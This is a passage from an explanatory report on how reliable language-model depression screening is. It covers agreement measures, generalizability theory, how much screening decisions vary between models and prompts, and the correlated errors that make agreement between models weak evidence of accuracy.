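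Negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the rare symptom, positive agreement is 0% and negative agreement is 95%. For the common one, both are 90%. Positive agreement measures how likely one model is to flag a symptom that another has flagged, which a clinician might well want to know.

### Splitting disagreement by its source

Generalizability theory, which researchers in education have long used to study human examiners, separates the sources of disagreement. When several models score the same people more than once, it divides the variance in scores into four parts:

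- The person part is the variance between people's average scores across all models and runs.
- The model part comes from some models scoring everyone higher than others do.
- The person-by-model part comes from models disagreeing about particular people, beyond their general tendency to score high or low.
- The residual is the variation between runs of the same model on the same person.

The repeated runs are necessary because, with only one run per model, nobody can separate the last two parts. In this made-up example, two models each score four people twice on the PHQ-8:

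| Person | Model 1, two runs | Model 2, two runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 10, 8 | 6 |
| B | 8, 6 | 8, 10 | 8 |
| C | 8, 10 | 18, 16 | 13 |
| D | 14, 12 | 16, 18 | 15 |

An analysis of variance gives these estimates:

| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 16.0 | 50% |
| Model | 11.7 | 36% |
| Person-by-model | 2.3 | 7% |
| Residual | 2.0 | 6% |

The dependability coefficient is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people, with every other part counted as error, so it suits decisions based on a cut-off. For a score from one model and one run, it is 16 / 32, or 0.50. If only the order of the people matters, the model part no longer counts as error and the result is 0.79. Tavakol and Brennan (2013) explain in *Medical education assessment* that the choice depends on whether the user is interested in people's ranking or their actual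 scores.

A developer who ran only one of these models twice would see much better agreement, with an ICC of about 0.90, because the second run repeats the model's general tendency to score high or low and its errors specific to each person. Both kinds of error become visible only when another model scores the same people.

Averaging over more models or runs reduces the error. With nₘ models and nᵣ runs of each, dependability is:

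Φ = σ²ₚ / [σ²ₚ + (σ²ₘ + σ²ₚₘ) / nₘ + σ²ₑ / (nₘ × nᵣ)]

σ²ₚₘ is the person-by-model variance and σ²ₑ is the residual variance. In the example, running one model five times raises dependability only from 0.50 to 0.53, while running each of the two models once raises it to 0.67.

Kishore found the same pattern in a larger simulation, in which three models, each using four versions of a prompt, scored 120 pieces of writing five times. Agreement between runs was 0.91 to 0.94, but the dependability of a single score was 0.67. Using five runs raised it to 0.71, while using one run from each of the three models raised it to 0.82. Real models can differ far more than the simulated ones did. Lin found that the choice of model accounted for more of the variance in depression scores than stable differences between people did.

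Estimates of the model part are very imprecise when there are only a few models. In Kishore's simulation, the estimate was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 4.1. A service that will always use the same models can avoid this problem by treating them as a fixed panel. This also raises the coefficient, but the result then applies only to that panel. If the service replaces a model, it has to measure dependability again.

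Dependability also varies with the cut-off. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that adds the squared distance between the average score and the cut-off to both the numerator and the denominator. The average in the made-up example is 10.5, so dependability is 0.50 at a cut-off of 10 and 0.87 at a cut-off of 20. The decision is easier at 20 because most people score well below it. As with percent agreement on a rare symptom, a high figure may mean only that few cases were difficult.

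None of these coefficients shows whether people's scores differ because of what the scores are meant to measure. Kishore made the simulated models give higher scores to longer texts. All the models shared this bias, so it counted as a difference between people and increased the apparent reliability. The models' average score also correlated at 0.88 with the average score of simulated human raters, well above the usual benchmark of 0.70. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each text. A similar check on depression scores would need a criterion to compare them with, which a service without labels lacks.

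### What item spread and the coefficients each leave out

The two forms of the ICC, together with positive agreement, show whether the disagreement is large compared with the differences between patients, whether one model always scores higher, and whether the models flag the same people. The average spread on an item does not show any of this. These measures need scores from a whole group, though, and they do not show how many points apart the models are or which patients they disagree about. A developer can calculate the spread for a single patient, in points on the questionnaire.

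The coefficients also change with the group being measured. De Vet and colleagues compare weighing adults with weighing newborn babies. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters among adults, who weigh from about 50 kg to over 100 kg, but it makes the same scales unsuitable for babies, who weigh between about 1.5 and 5 kg.

Suppose the measurement error in a total depression score has a standard deviation of 2 points. In a hospital sample where people's true scores have a standard deviation of 6, reliability is 36 / (36 + 4), or 0.90. In a general practice sample where true scores have a standard deviation of 3, reliability is 9 / (9 + 4), or 0.69, even though the models and the amount of error are the same. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reliability coefficient from a hospital study will hold in general practice.

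De Vet and colleagues argue that clinicians deciding about individual patients need measures of agreement, because they want to know whether a colleague would reach the same conclusion. They consider reliability more appropriate for finding out whether a test can pick out patients in a large population. Automated screening involves both, so a developer needs to report the spread in points as well as a coefficient, and describe the group the coefficient came from.

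### Scores and supporting words in a study of 111 speakers

*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these properties in the same people. During the COVID-19 lockdown, 111 people in Scotland recorded themselves talking about their daily lives for one to two minutes. The same day, they completed the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which scores anxiety and depression separately from 0 to 21. Three small open models, Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, estimated both scores from the transcripts and listed the words that had influenced their estimates. Each model ran three times on a manual transcript of each recording and three times on each of three automatic transcripts. The automatic transcripts came from different sizes of the speech recognition system Whisper and had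 errors in 9% to 10% of words.

Phi-4 and Gemma were highly repeatable on every kind of transcript, with between-run ICCs of 0.89 to 0.96. Llama's ICCs were 0.75 for anxiety and 0.82 for depression on the manual transcripts, but fell to 0.36 and 0.38 on transcripts from the smallest Whisper model. A developer who tested Llama only on manual transcripts would have missed this drop.

Llama still agreed moderately well with the other models on those transcripts, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. This was possible because Loweimi and colleagues averaged each model's three runs before comparing models, which cancelled out some of the variation between runs. A service that ran Llama once per patient would see less agreement. The strongest agreement was between Phi-4 and Gemma on the manual transcripts, at 0.87 for anxiety and 0.84 for depression. These rank correlations depend only on the order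 of the scores, so they do not show whether the models would put the same people above a cut-off.

The models agreed with one another more than with the questionnaire. Correlations between their estimates and people's own HADS scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Greater repeatability did not reliably bring greater validity. For depression, on transcripts from the smallest version of Whisper, the ICC across runs was 0.95 for Gemma and 0.38 for Llama, but the correlation with the questionnaire was 0.38 for Gemma and 0.42 for Llama. With 111 people, that small difference in validity could easily be chance, but Gemma's much better repeatability gave it no visible advantage. Similarly, Lin found that raters' internal consistency, which is how closely a rater's scores on different items go together, was unrelated to how well they ranked people.

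The models agreed least on the supporting words. Loweimi and colleagues divided the number of words that two models both listed by the number that either listed, giving a score from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical lists). The average overlap between models was 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. They concluded that the models agreed far more on their predictions than on the reasons for them.

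This conclusion is plausible, but the measure probably overstates the difference. If one model cites "lonely" and another cites "by myself", the measure doesn't count this as agreement, even though both phrases point to the same thing. Llama also often listed clinical labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's own words. The words a model lists may also differ from the ones that affected its score.

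Loweimi and colleagues advise treating a word as strong evidence only if several models or runs cite it. That would remove many idiosyncratic choices, but one of the words the models cited most often for anxiety was "erm". The speakers had a median age of 62, and the researchers suspect that Phi-4 mistook ordinary hesitation in older people's speech for anxiety. Whisper tends to leave out such hesitations. Phi-4's correlation with the anxiety questionnaire was 0.47 on the manual transcripts, 0.50 on those from two versions of Whisper and 0.43 on those from a third, so the evidence for this explanation is weak. If the explanation is right, a clinician who trusted only words that several models cited would still have seen "erm" listed as a sign of anxiety.

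## How much the result depends on which model is used

Loweimi and colleagues compared three models. In October 2026, Lin published a comparison of 880 raters that scored the same interviews for depression. Many ranked people well, but replacing one of these raters with another changed the screening decision for 40% of people on average.

### The design of the study

Lin's main material was 189 research interviews with adults, conducted by an animated character that a human operator controlled from another room. Participants had filled in the PHQ-8 beforehand, and 57 of them (30.2%) scored 10 or more. These questionnaires served as the criterion. Lin pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis code before comparing any model's output with the criterion.

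Each rater was one combination of five choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | 11 open models from six developers, with about 1 to 21 billion parameters |
| Instruction | Complete the PHQ-8 for the participant; rate as an experienced psychiatrist; rate only symptoms the participant explicitly reports; answer as the participant would; use every cue, including tone |
| Transcript | The participant's speech only; the whole conversation |
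| Answer | A digit for each item; a letter for each item; a letter with the order reversed; one overall total |
| Scoring rule | The most likely answer; the average weighted by probability |

Multiplying the options (11 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2) gives 880 combinations. Lin then applied the same procedure once to the 86 interviews with an autonomous interviewer. This tested whether the findings held for new people and automatic transcripts, but both sets of interviews came from the same laboratory.

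### Differences between models and differences between people

Lin used generalizability theory to divide up the variance in the total scores. This analysis covered the 330 raters that scored each item as a weighted average and summed the item scores.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 30.0% |
| Model combined with answer format | 15.8% |
| Person | 10.5% |
| Person combined with model | 8.1% |
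| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| All other sources | 22.0% |

The model share was nearly three times the person share. The second row means that changing the answer format shifted some models' scores more than others'. The sources involving the person add up to only 31%, even if all of them count as information about the person.

A few unusual raters could have produced this result, so Lin repeated the analysis with narrower sets of raters. The model variance was still 2.4 times the person variance when all raters answered in digits, and 3.0 times when they all used one neutral instruction, one format and one transcript type. Leaving out each developer's models in turn gave ratios from 1.9 to 6.3. In the new interviews, the model accounted for 26.2% of the variance and the person for 13.0%.

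For a score from one model with one instruction, format and transcript type, dependability was 0.11. In Kishore's simulation, the equivalent figure was 0.67. Averaging helped, but only up to a point:

| Scores averaged over | Reliability of people's order | Dependability of actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 1 instruction, 1 format | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 3 models, 1 instruction, 1 format | 0.58 | 0.21 |
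| 11 models, 1 instruction, 1 format | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 11 models, 5 instructions, 3 formats | 0.85 | 0.55 |

*All rows also average over the two transcript types. With one type, the last row falls to 0.82 and 0.53.*

The variance components explain why dependability stays so low. The variance between models was 6.94 squared points. Averaging over 11 models divides that by 11, leaving 0.63, which is still about a quarter of the variance between people (2.44) and the largest single source of error left in the last row. Treating the 11 models as a fixed panel would raise these coefficients.

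Other kinds of text show a similar pattern. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts. Averaged over 13 measures, differences between the transcripts accounted for 34.4% of the variance in scores, and differences between the models' average scores accounted for 33.4%. Differences between the transcripts accounted for 74% of the variance for sentiment (how positive the language was) but only 13% for integrity. A developer therefore can't assume that models that agree on one quality of a text will agree on another.

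### Disagreement about screening decisions

A large share of variance doesn't show how many patients would receive a different result, so Lin also compared decisions at the cut-off of 10. If a share π of the raters flag a person, the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree about that person is close to:

2π(1 − π)

The measure of disagreement is zero when the raters are unanimous and has a maximum of 50% when they split evenly. Exactly half of the 880 raters flagged one participant who reported mild symptoms, with a PHQ-8 total of 5. No participant got the same decision from every rater. For 91% of participants, the share of raters flagging them was between 20% and 80%.

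Lin averaged the chance of disagreement over all participants for several groups of raters:

| Raters compared | Number | Average chance that two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 880 | 44% |
| AUC of at least 0.70 | 540 | 40% |
| Conventional choices only | 44 | 31% |
| AUC, sensitivity and specificity all at least 0.70 | 75 | 12% |

The raters in the third group used the questionnaire or psychiatrist instruction, digits, weighted averages and summed items. A developer could choose these raters without labels, but would need labels to calculate the sensitivity and specificity used to choose the 75 raters in the last row.

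Lin's selection of raters also partly explains the low figure in the last row. When 30.2% of people have a positive PHQ-8, a rater whose sensitivity and specificity are both at least 0.70 must flag between 21% and 51% of people, so the selection excludes every rater that flags nearly everyone or nearly no one. Even so, the 75 selected raters were not unanimous for 53% of participants.

Raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed about people with few or no symptoms as much as they did about anyone else, so borderline cases do not explain the disagreement. On average, 35% of these raters flagged participants whose PHQ-8 total was 4 or less.

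### How many people are flagged, and which people

Most of the disagreement arose because some raters flagged far more people than others. The share flagged ranged from 0% to 100% and closely followed the rater's offset, meaning how far its scores were above or below the PHQ-8 on average. A curve based on the offset accounted for 91% of the variation. Near the middle of the curve, a rater whose offset was one point higher flagged another 13 people in every 100. Some of this relationship is built in, since the same scores determine both the offset and the number of people above the cut-off. But Lin applied the curve unchanged to the new interviews, and it still accounted for 90% of the variation.

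The AUC does not reflect the offset, so two raters can have almost the same AUC and still produce very different referral lists. Lin compares typical configurations of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B:

| Per 100 people, 30 of them positive on the PHQ-8 | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the model's configurations (median) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 29 |
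| Wrongly flagged | 8 | 51 |
| Missed | 14 | 1 |

This example is extreme because Lin chose the pair with the largest difference in the share flagged among models whose typical configurations had nearly equal AUCs. A model's typical configuration is the one with its median AUC, and Qwen2.5 7B's happened to be strict. Across all 80 Qwen2.5 7B configurations, the median share flagged was 67%, compared with 85% for Mistral. The gap of 56 people therefore reflects the instruction, format and scoring rule as well as the model. A more representative figure is 28 people in 100, the median difference between raters whose AUCs were at least 0.70 and within 0.02 of each other.

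To separate disagreement about how many people to flag from disagreement about which people, Lin used an identity. If raters A and B flag shares p_A and p_B of people, then:

P(A ≠ B) = |p_A − p_B| + 2 × min{P(A only), P(B only)}

"A only" means that A flags a person and B does not, and "B only" means the reverse. The total disagreement is P(A only) plus P(B only), and the difference between the shares of people A and B flag is P(A only) minus P(B only). The total disagreement is therefore the size of that difference plus twice the smaller of P(A only) and P(B only).

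Qwen2.5 flags 24 people in 100 and Mistral flags 80, so they must disagree about at least 56 people, however similar their rankings are. They disagree about exactly 56 if Mistral flags everyone Qwen2.5 flags. If Mistral doesn't flag five of those 24 people, it shares 19 with Qwen2.5 and flags another 61. The models then disagree about 66 people, which is 56 plus two for each of the five.

Across all pairs of raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, differences in the share of people each rater flagged accounted for 38 percentage points of the 40% disagreement, and everything else accounted for only 2.3. Lenient raters flagged almost everyone strict raters flagged, and also flagged others.

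This does not mean that the raters put people in nearly the same order. When one rater flags 80 people in 100, only 20 remain for the other to flag alone, so the second term cannot get very large. Lin therefore had every rater select the same number of people, its 57 highest-scoring participants, to match the number who were positive on the PHQ-8.

On average, two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 still disagreed on 18% of participants, or about 34 people. Half of these people were only on one rater's list and half only on the other's, so replacing one rater with the other changed about 17 of the 57 names (30%). Two lists drawn at random would have differed on 42% of participants, so the raters shared much of their ranking. Disagreement was 20% in the new interviews, and 25% in the original set when Lin compared one fixed configuration per model without selecting for accuracy.

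Disagreement looks smaller as a share of all participants when the list is shorter. When each rater selected only the top tenth, two raters differed on 9% of participants, but 46% of the people on each list were missing from the other. A service with few appointments would need the second figure.

The two kinds of disagreement also affect different people. At the cut-off of 10, almost half of all disagreement concerned participants with PHQ-8 totals of 4 or less. When raters had the same number of places, the chance of disagreement fell to 9% for that group, but was 27% for people with totals of 10 to 14 and 25% for those with 15 or more. Correcting offsets with local labels can remove many unnecessary referrals, but raters will still disagree about which people with more symptoms to refer. Lin added the equal-places analyses after seeing the results for the new interviews, so they are exploratory.

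### Answer letters, instructions and software

Lin measured the effect of each choice by comparing raters that differed only in that choice. The table shows the median share of participants whose decision changed.

| Choice changed | At the cut-off of 10 | With equal numbers selected |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
| The next larger model in the same family | 28% | 22% |
| One overall total instead of summed items | 24% | 15% |
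| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| The whole conversation instead of the participant's speech | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist instruction instead of the questionnaire's | 7% | 8% |

Some of these changes involve clinical decisions, such as how to treat missing information. The Georgia Tech prompt included an instruction to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent. In Lin's study, that instruction lowered the median share flagged by 27 percentage points.

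Reversing the answer letters has no clinical meaning, since the interview and symptom descriptions stay the same. In one version, A meant "not at all" and D meant "nearly every day", and in the other the order was reversed. The share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by 85 in the most affected model. The reversal also changed which people were selected when the number selected was held fixed, so correcting for an offset would not undo the effect. Answering in digits avoided the problem and ranked people better, with a median AUC of 0.78 for summed items, compared with 0.71 for letters and 0.66 for reversed letters.

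The software that runs the model also mattered. Lin ran Qwen2.5 7B at higher numerical precision in one software library and as a compressed file in another. With the same prompts and scoring rules, a median of 21% of decisions changed, and up to 35% for some configurations. Because the library and the compression changed together, their effects can't be separated. This may not matter much to a clinic, because a supplier could change both without changing the model's name. Replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones changed a median of 5% of decisions, and 37% in the worst case.

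Giving several models the same prompt, as Miyaguchi and colleagues did, leaves most of these choices untested. For instance, if all the models receive the letters in one order, the spread between their results cannot show what the other order would have produced.

### Checks that need no labels

Lin also examined whether a developer could identify the more accurate raters without labels, by calculating how closely three kinds of consistency tracked the AUC across raters: consistency between the eight items, between instructions and between repeated runs.

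| Type of consistency | Correlation with AUC |
|---|---|
| Between the eight items (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.02 |
| Between different instructions | 0.71 |
| Between repeated runs at temperature 1 | 0.76 |

Cronbach's alpha was high for most raters, with a median of 0.91, but it was almost no help in identifying the more accurate ones. A model can score all eight items from a general impression that someone is depressed, and the items will then be consistent whether or not that impression is right.

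Agreement between instructions was much more informative, and remained so in the new interviews, where the correlation was 0.67. Before testing it on those interviews, Lin decided to choose, for each model, the configuration whose scores changed least when the instruction changed. As Lin had predicted, the chosen configuration had a higher AUC than the model's median configuration, in nine of the 11 models.

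The comparison gave the rule an advantage, however, because the rule could choose only configurations that used weighted averages, while the median also included those that took the most likely answer, a cruder method. The rule beat configurations that answered in digits in six models, but its average AUC was slightly lower than theirs. It beat a default fixed in advance (the questionnaire's own instruction, digits, the participant's speech and weighted averages) in five models, again with a slightly lower average AUC. Most of the rule's apparent benefit came from avoiding answers in letters, which a developer can do without running the check.

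Therefore, if rewording the prompt greatly changes a score, the rater may well be a poor one, but a stable score does not show that the rater is better than a sensible default. None of the three checks compares different models, so these correlations do not show whether agreement between models tracks accuracy.

### No clinicians rated the same transcripts

Lin's criterion was a self-report questionnaire, so the study cannot show which raters would have agreed with a diagnostic interview. This limits the accuracy results more than the disagreement results, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the correct answer. The lack of clinician ratings is a larger gap, because without them it is unknown whether two clinicians would also have disagreed 40% of the time.

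*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial comparison. An actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia in three filmed psychiatric interviews. After watching the videos, 108 mostly early-career clinicians rated 100 symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Two clinicians gave the same rating 65.4% of the time, and individual clinicians matched an expert panel on 36% to 89% of the symptoms in an interview.

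Ten models rated the same symptoms from transcripts. When the prompt included the official symptom definitions, their overall accuracy ranged from 49% to 72%, compared with an average of 68% for the clinicians. As in Lin's study, the effect of a prompt depended on the model. Adding the definitions raised accuracy from 70% to 72% for both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro but lowered it from 67% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

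These figures do not show whether models disagree more than clinicians do, because a three-way rating of one symptom is a different task from deciding whether a total reaches 10, and because the clinicians could see the patient. Models should be judged against the disagreement between clinicians doing the same task.

### Larger and newer models

The most important limitation of Lin's study is its choice of models. The licence for the interviews required them to be processed on a local computer, which ruled out commercial models, and the largest model used had 21 billion parameters. Lin also read the answer probabilities directly, so the models did not write out any reasoning before answering. Both restrictions could have increased disagreement between the models.

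Larger models in the study ranked people better, with a correlation of 0.82 between size and median AUC, but their offsets remained. Among the three largest models, the median share of people flagged across configurations was 14% for gpt-oss 20B, 33% for Qwen2.5 14B and 24% for Llama 3.1 8B. That range is much narrower than the 14% to 99% across all 11 models, but Qwen2.5 14B still flagged more than twice as many people as gpt-oss 20B.

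Studies with larger models also found less variation in accuracy. Kebe and colleagues' models with at least 14 billion parameters had average errors of 3.6 to 4.8 points for summed items on a 60-point scale. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* (2026), agreement with researchers' severity ratings rose from an ICC of 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters to between 0.74 and 0.77 for models with 70 to 80 billion. But two models can have the same average error when one scores people too high and the other too low. Kebe and colleagues' interviews also asked about every symptom on the scale, so the models had less to infer.

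Kebe and colleagues' results suggest that written reasoning would have helped some of Lin's raters. They tested one model with and without reasoning. When the prompt contained symptom definitions and worked examples, the average error per item was 0.89 points with reasoning and 0.88 without. When the prompt contained neither, the error was 0.97 with reasoning and 1.15 without. Lin's prompts were closer to the ones with neither, since they gave the questionnaire's wording and answer options but no definitions or examples.

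The newest models that researchers have compared directly agree with each other more than earlier ones did, though still not on everything. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of their transcripts with OpenAI and Google models from September 2026. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for sentiment, from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers spoke, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the share of specific details in their answers. These are rank correlations, so they do not show whether offsets between the models' scores also shrank.

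Some commercial models had large offsets in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o gave the simulated patients average totals 17 points apart. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the prompt can reduce such differences. In that study, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash estimated the probability that each of 2,186 students would screen positive on a depression scale, given the student's results on several other questionnaires. A probability of 0.5 or more counted as positive.

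With a basic prompt, GPT and Gemini had similar AUCs (0.80 and 0.81), but their decisions differed much more in quality. GPT scored 0.71 and Gemini 0.56 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. With a fuller prompt that included four example students, GPT and Gemini both scored 0.73 and Claude scored 0.71. The researchers changed several parts of the prompt at once, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. They also took the examples from students whose depression results they already knew, which a service without labels could not do.

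Models with similar accuracy still differed in how consistently they repeated their decisions. Yang and colleagues ran two of their best combinations of model and prompt ten times on another 2,258 students. The GPT version's decisions changed between runs for 23.6% of the students, compared with 1.5% for the Gemini version. In a test with 400 students, setting GPT's temperature to 0 made little difference, with 15.5% inconsistent decisions compared with 16.5% at a temperature of 0.1.

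## When models agree and are wrong

Two models that give a patient the same score may both be right or may have made the same mistake, and a developer cannot tell which from the scores alone, whereas different scores mean that at least one model is wrong. The value of agreement as a reliability check therefore depends on how often the models are wrong about the same people. On most tasks researchers have tested, models are wrong about the same cases far more often than they would be by chance, and there are signs of this in depression ratings too.

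### The argument for trusting agreement

The argument has four steps:

1. Each model does better than chance.
2. The models' errors are independent, so an error by one model does not make an error by another more likely.
3. Two models are therefore rarely wrong about the same patient.
4. So when they agree, the score is probably correct.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces this reasoning to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. According to the theorem, if each voter is better than chance and votes independently, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group.

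The first premise usually holds on average, since most of the raters Lin tested ranked people much better than chance. It can still fail for particular groups. A model that is right about 80% of patients might be wrong about nearly everyone who plays down their symptoms. If other models have the same weakness, adding them makes a wrong majority more likely for those patients.

Steps 3 and 4 depend on the second premise. If two models always made the same errors on the same patients, they would agree on every patient, and the second model would add no information.

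### Calculating how often two models are wrong together

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate of joint errors. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the rate expected if the errors are independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose two models each wrongly flag 20% of healthy people. If their errors are independent, both models flag 4% of healthy people (0.2 × 0.2). If ρ is 0.4, the second term adds 6.4 percentage points (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8), and the joint rate is 10.4%.

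The rate at which two models are both wrong cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model. Below that limit, it depends on how much their errors overlap. If the models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, and in 5% when the weaker model also makes every error the better model makes.

The effect on patients also depends on how common the condition is. In the next table, 10% of people have it, and each model misses 20% of them and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else. With one model, 31% of the people flagged have the condition, compared with 2.7% of those not flagged.

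| Correlation between errors | Models agree | Share with the condition when both flag | Share with the condition when neither flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 64% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 81% | 43% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100% | 31% | 2.7% |

As the correlation rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In this example, each model's accuracy is the same in every row, and the only change is that the models share more errors. A developer who replaced one model and saw agreement rise from 68% to 81% might mistake this for an improvement in screening.

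### How many independent raters a panel is worth

For a larger panel, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling. If k models have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent errors divides their variance by k. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so the panel does no better than a smaller number of independent raters.

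Nine models whose errors have an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent raters, and four are equivalent to about 1.8. Adding more models soon makes little difference, because the equivalent number of independent raters can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. If the errors of the four models in the 2025 Georgia Tech study were this closely correlated, agreement among all four would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent raters.

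### Shared errors on other tasks

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli's own experiment. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. Like most research on shared errors, the experiment did not involve clinical ratings, so the effect may be larger or smaller in depression screening.

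The models' majority vote was right for 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model for 71.8%. A simulation that assumed independent errors predicted about 94% for the majority vote, after accounting for each model's error pattern and the difficulty of the pairs. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those pairs.

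Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagree about, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent raters. Simulated panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters across three sets of questions. Rewording the prompt and changing the temperature hardly affected the correlation between the models, and asking them to reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

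Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

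Random choice is a low baseline, because even unrelated models could pick the same plausible wrong option. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing old models with more accurate ones should therefore reduce the number of errors, but models may be more likely to share the errors that remain.

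In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to item scoring. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated essays, chatbot replies and other texts on scales with ordered levels. So did Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer but writes no text. On all seven sets of ordered ratings, the four models agreed with one another more than with human raters. For essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and human raters.

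On six of the seven sets, all four models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. Checking whether the models agree cannot reveal this shared offset. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the other models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, even though Jev works quite differently from them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

Agreement between repeated runs of one model is even weaker evidence. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science and mathematics questions, asking each question 50 times. The most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the 50 answers agreed, but the correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. On science questions where at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers matched, the most common answer was wrong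 48% of the time.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Their preferences for particular option letters alone would have produced about five matches. GPT-4.1's overlap with Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, but its overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 (six of 12) could have been chance. The test was small and exploratory, and a few answer keys may have been wrong.

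In a large panel, even the correlations between pairs of models can understate how often every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, the share of open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions that every model got wrong was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the pairwise correlations implied. No method of voting or choosing between the models' answers can correct those errors. For multiple-choice questions, the share that every model got wrong was close to zero, possibly in part because, with so many models, at least one is likely to guess correctly.

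### Pairing models from different companies

Kohli's results suggest that choosing models from different companies does little to avoid shared errors. In each of the three pairs with the most closely correlated errors, the two models came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number of raters from 2.2 to 1.9.

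Gorbett and colleagues tested this strategy with 15 open models from five families. They paired the models and counted how often both accepted a false claim as true. To estimate each model's judgement, they used probes, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input instead of its written answer.

| | Correlation between errors | False claims that both accepted |
|---|---|---|
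| First type of probe, same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| First type of probe, different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Second type of probe, same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Second type of probe, different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation for both types of probe, but joint errors fell slightly for one type and rose slightly for the other. Both changes in joint errors were small compared with the differences between individual pairs, whose joint error rates ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

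The joint-error formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two models that each wrongly flag 20% of healthy people, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces joint errors from 10.4% to 8.8% of healthy people. Lowering both error rates to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.4 reduces joint errors to 7.4%. A second model from another company can even increase joint errors if it is less accurate.

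A developer needs labels to measure how often models err and how correlated their errors are, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Their method uses pairs of statements that cannot both be true. In depression screening, a pair might be "this person has slept normally for the past two weeks" and its negation. If two models each accept both statements, both have accepted a false one.

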